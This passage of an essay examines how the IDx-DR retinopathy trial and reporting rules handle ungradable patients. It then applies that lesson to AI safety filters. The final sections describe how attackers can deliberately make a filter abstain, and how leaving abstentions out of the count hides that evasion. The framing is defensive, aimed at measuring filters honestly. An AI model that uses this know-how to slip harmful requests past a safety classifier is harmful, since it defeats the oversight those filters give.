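| 2.0 | 819 | 173 | 25 | 556 | 65 |
| 2.3 | 809 | 171 | 24 | 553 | 61 |

The new version gives ten fewer patients a result, a net loss of five right results and five wrong ones. Because wrong results were already much rarer, both percentages rose. Yet the new version clears three fewer healthy patients. If clinics refer everyone without a result, its specificity is slightly lower than the old version's, although the published figure is higher. It also misses one fewer diseased patient, so the change may still be worthwhile.

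### The 40 patients without a reference grade

The other 40 patients left out had no reference grade, so nobody knows whether they had the disease. Unlike the 33, they may well have received a result from IDx-DR, but nobody can check it.

Abràmoff and colleagues ran a worst-case analysis for only these 40 patients, assuming that IDx-DR's result was wrong for every one. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, and they concluded that the trial would still have passed. The abstract compares the sensitivity of 87.2% with a target of 85%, but the formal test only had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75%.

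A sensitivity of 80.7% implies that about 16 of the 40 had a negative result, since 173 of 214 is 80.8%. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 76.7% to 84.2%, which is too narrow for so few patients. An ordinary binomial interval runs from about 75% to 86%, so the result barely clears the limit.

Once the ungradable patients are included, the trial's result depends on how they are counted. If the 10 diseased ones count as misses too, sensitivity is 173/224, or 77.2% (interval about 71% to 82%), and the trial fails its test. If they count as referrals, sensitivity is 183/224, or 81.7% (interval about 76% to 86%), and the trial passes. Both figures are very pessimistic, since both are calculated as if IDx-DR was wrong about every patient for whom it couldn't be checked.

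The FDA's summary is inconsistent about the two groups. Some passages give 38 ungradable patients and 35 without a reference grade, but the imageability calculation uses 33 ungradable patients. The summary also describes the worst case differently, as the assumption that all 35 had the disease. That can't be right, because it would leave specificity unchanged.

### What the reporting rules ask for

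Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, separate two kinds of inconclusive result. A valid one comes from a test that worked but gave an answer in the grey zone, and a repeat would probably do the same. An invalid one comes from a test that failed, for example because the sample was contaminated, and a repeat may well succeed. They recommend a three-by-two table with the same six cells as Simel's, but only for valid results. They also recommend reporting invalid results separately, with their causes and any link to the disease.

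Under this rule, IDx-DR's ungradable images are invalid results and don't belong in the middle row of the table. The analysis should still account for them, because Shinkins and colleagues want it to follow how doctors will use the test, and doctors have to decide what to do next for a patient whose photographs failed six times.

Shinkins and colleagues use the example of a type of CT scan for bladder cancer, in which 111 of 747 patients had valid but inconclusive results. Leaving out those patients gives the scan a specificity of 100%, and 99% of its positive results are correct. But those patients would need a further examination of the bladder, so Shinkins and colleagues count them as positive. Specificity is then 83%, and 58% of positive results are correct.

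In a third situation, the reference standard gives no clear answer. Stahlmann and colleagues describe a nine-cell table by Schuetz and colleagues that adds a column for this situation. The 40 patients in the IDx-DR trial would go in that column.

Journals ask for less. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires authors to say how they handled indeterminate results in the test or the reference standard, but lets them choose the method. The EQUATOR Network's explanation of this item, *15. Indeterminate results*, lists dropping them, treating them as a separate category, and counting them all as errors or all as correct.

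Studies often fail to follow even this modest rule. Shinkins and colleagues found that 35% of 1,156 studies adequately reported whether they had inconclusive results. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 articles published in one radiology journal in 2015 and 2019, and fewer than 20% reported how they had handled indeterminate results.

The FDA takes a stricter position in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), calling it inappropriate to discard "equivocal" results. It defines these as any result other than positive or negative from a test used as instructed, which includes IDx-DR's "insufficient quality" output. One option it suggests is to report performance twice, counting these results first as positive and then as negative. For IDx-DR, the first method would give a sensitivity of 88.0% and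 a specificity of 86.3%, and the second would give 83.2% and 89.9%. The FDA also asks for the number of ambiguous results among patients with the disease and among those without it.

Abràmoff and colleagues give that number, so anyone can recalculate their figures, but they don't publish the two sets. They didn't have to, because the guidance is non-binding and covers two routes to market that IDx didn't take. They also call their design "intent to screen", yet their main analysis includes only patients with valid results from both the system and the reading centre. Under the stricter intention-to-diagnose convention, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends, the 33 would count as errors.

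The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR created a new class of device with its own federal regulations. Under eCFR's *Title 21*, makers of such software must test it "across the range of available device outcomes" and state on the label its performance for each output. The regulations don't specify how to count patients who get no result.

### A newer system with few ungradable patients

Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three trials of AEYE-DS, a competing system that needs only one photograph of each eye. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it. Operators had the same six attempts, with drops after the third, and more than 99% of patients got a result in every trial. The full title gives the number of patients as over 1,200, but the second trial re-examined 317 people from the first,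 so there were fewer than 900 different patients.

In the largest trial, sensitivity was 93.0%, specificity 91.4% and imageability 99.1%. These figures are consistent with 57 diseased and 405 healthy patients who received a result, and 4 patients who did not. If all 4 had the disease and were counted as misses, sensitivity would fall to 53/61, or 86.9%. Excluding fewer than 1% of patients can therefore raise measured sensitivity by six points, because only about one patient in eight had the disease. A safety filter's measured sensitivity is more vulnerable to this effect, since harmful requests may make up only 1% of its traffic.

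A high imageability rate also doesn't mean the analysis covers nearly everyone. The trial's baseline table lists 517 patients, but the imageability figure covers only 466. About 50 people were therefore left out for some other reason, perhaps because they lacked a usable reference grade.

### Patients and attackers

Filter developers could adopt the split between valid and invalid results unchanged. A request that scores in the grey zone is a valid abstention, and rerunning the same filter won't help. A timeout is an invalid abstention, and the system can rerun the filter on the same text. Asking the user to resubmit the request, as a clinic asks for another photograph, is riskier because an attacker can change the wording each time.

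Items whose true class is uncertain also need their own column. When annotators disagree about whether a request is harmful, the filter may have answered, but nobody can score the answer. A developer can assume that the filter got every disputed item wrong, as in the worst-case analysis that Abràmoff and colleagues ran for their 40 patients.

The trial's low abstention rate doesn't carry over to safety filters, because patients want a diagnosis and don't try to make their images ungradable. Cataracts can make an image ungradable, but they don't change in response to the software. Attackers can deliberately make a filter abstain, as they can with an altered copy of an input near the edge of a certified radius.

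Suppose the 208 patients with the disease wanted to avoid detection, and half of them managed to blur their photographs beyond use. IDx-DR would find 87.4% of the other 104, or about 91.

| Treatment of the ungradable patients | Sensitivity in the trial | Sensitivity if half the diseased blur their images |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from the count | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Count as positive | 88.0% | 93.7% |
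| Count as negative | 83.2% | 43.7% |

The figure that excludes ungradable patients does not change. Imageability would fall from 96.1% to about 85%, which anyone monitoring it would notice. But if harmful items were 1% of the total, as they may be for a filter, the same trick would lower coverage by only about half a percentage point.
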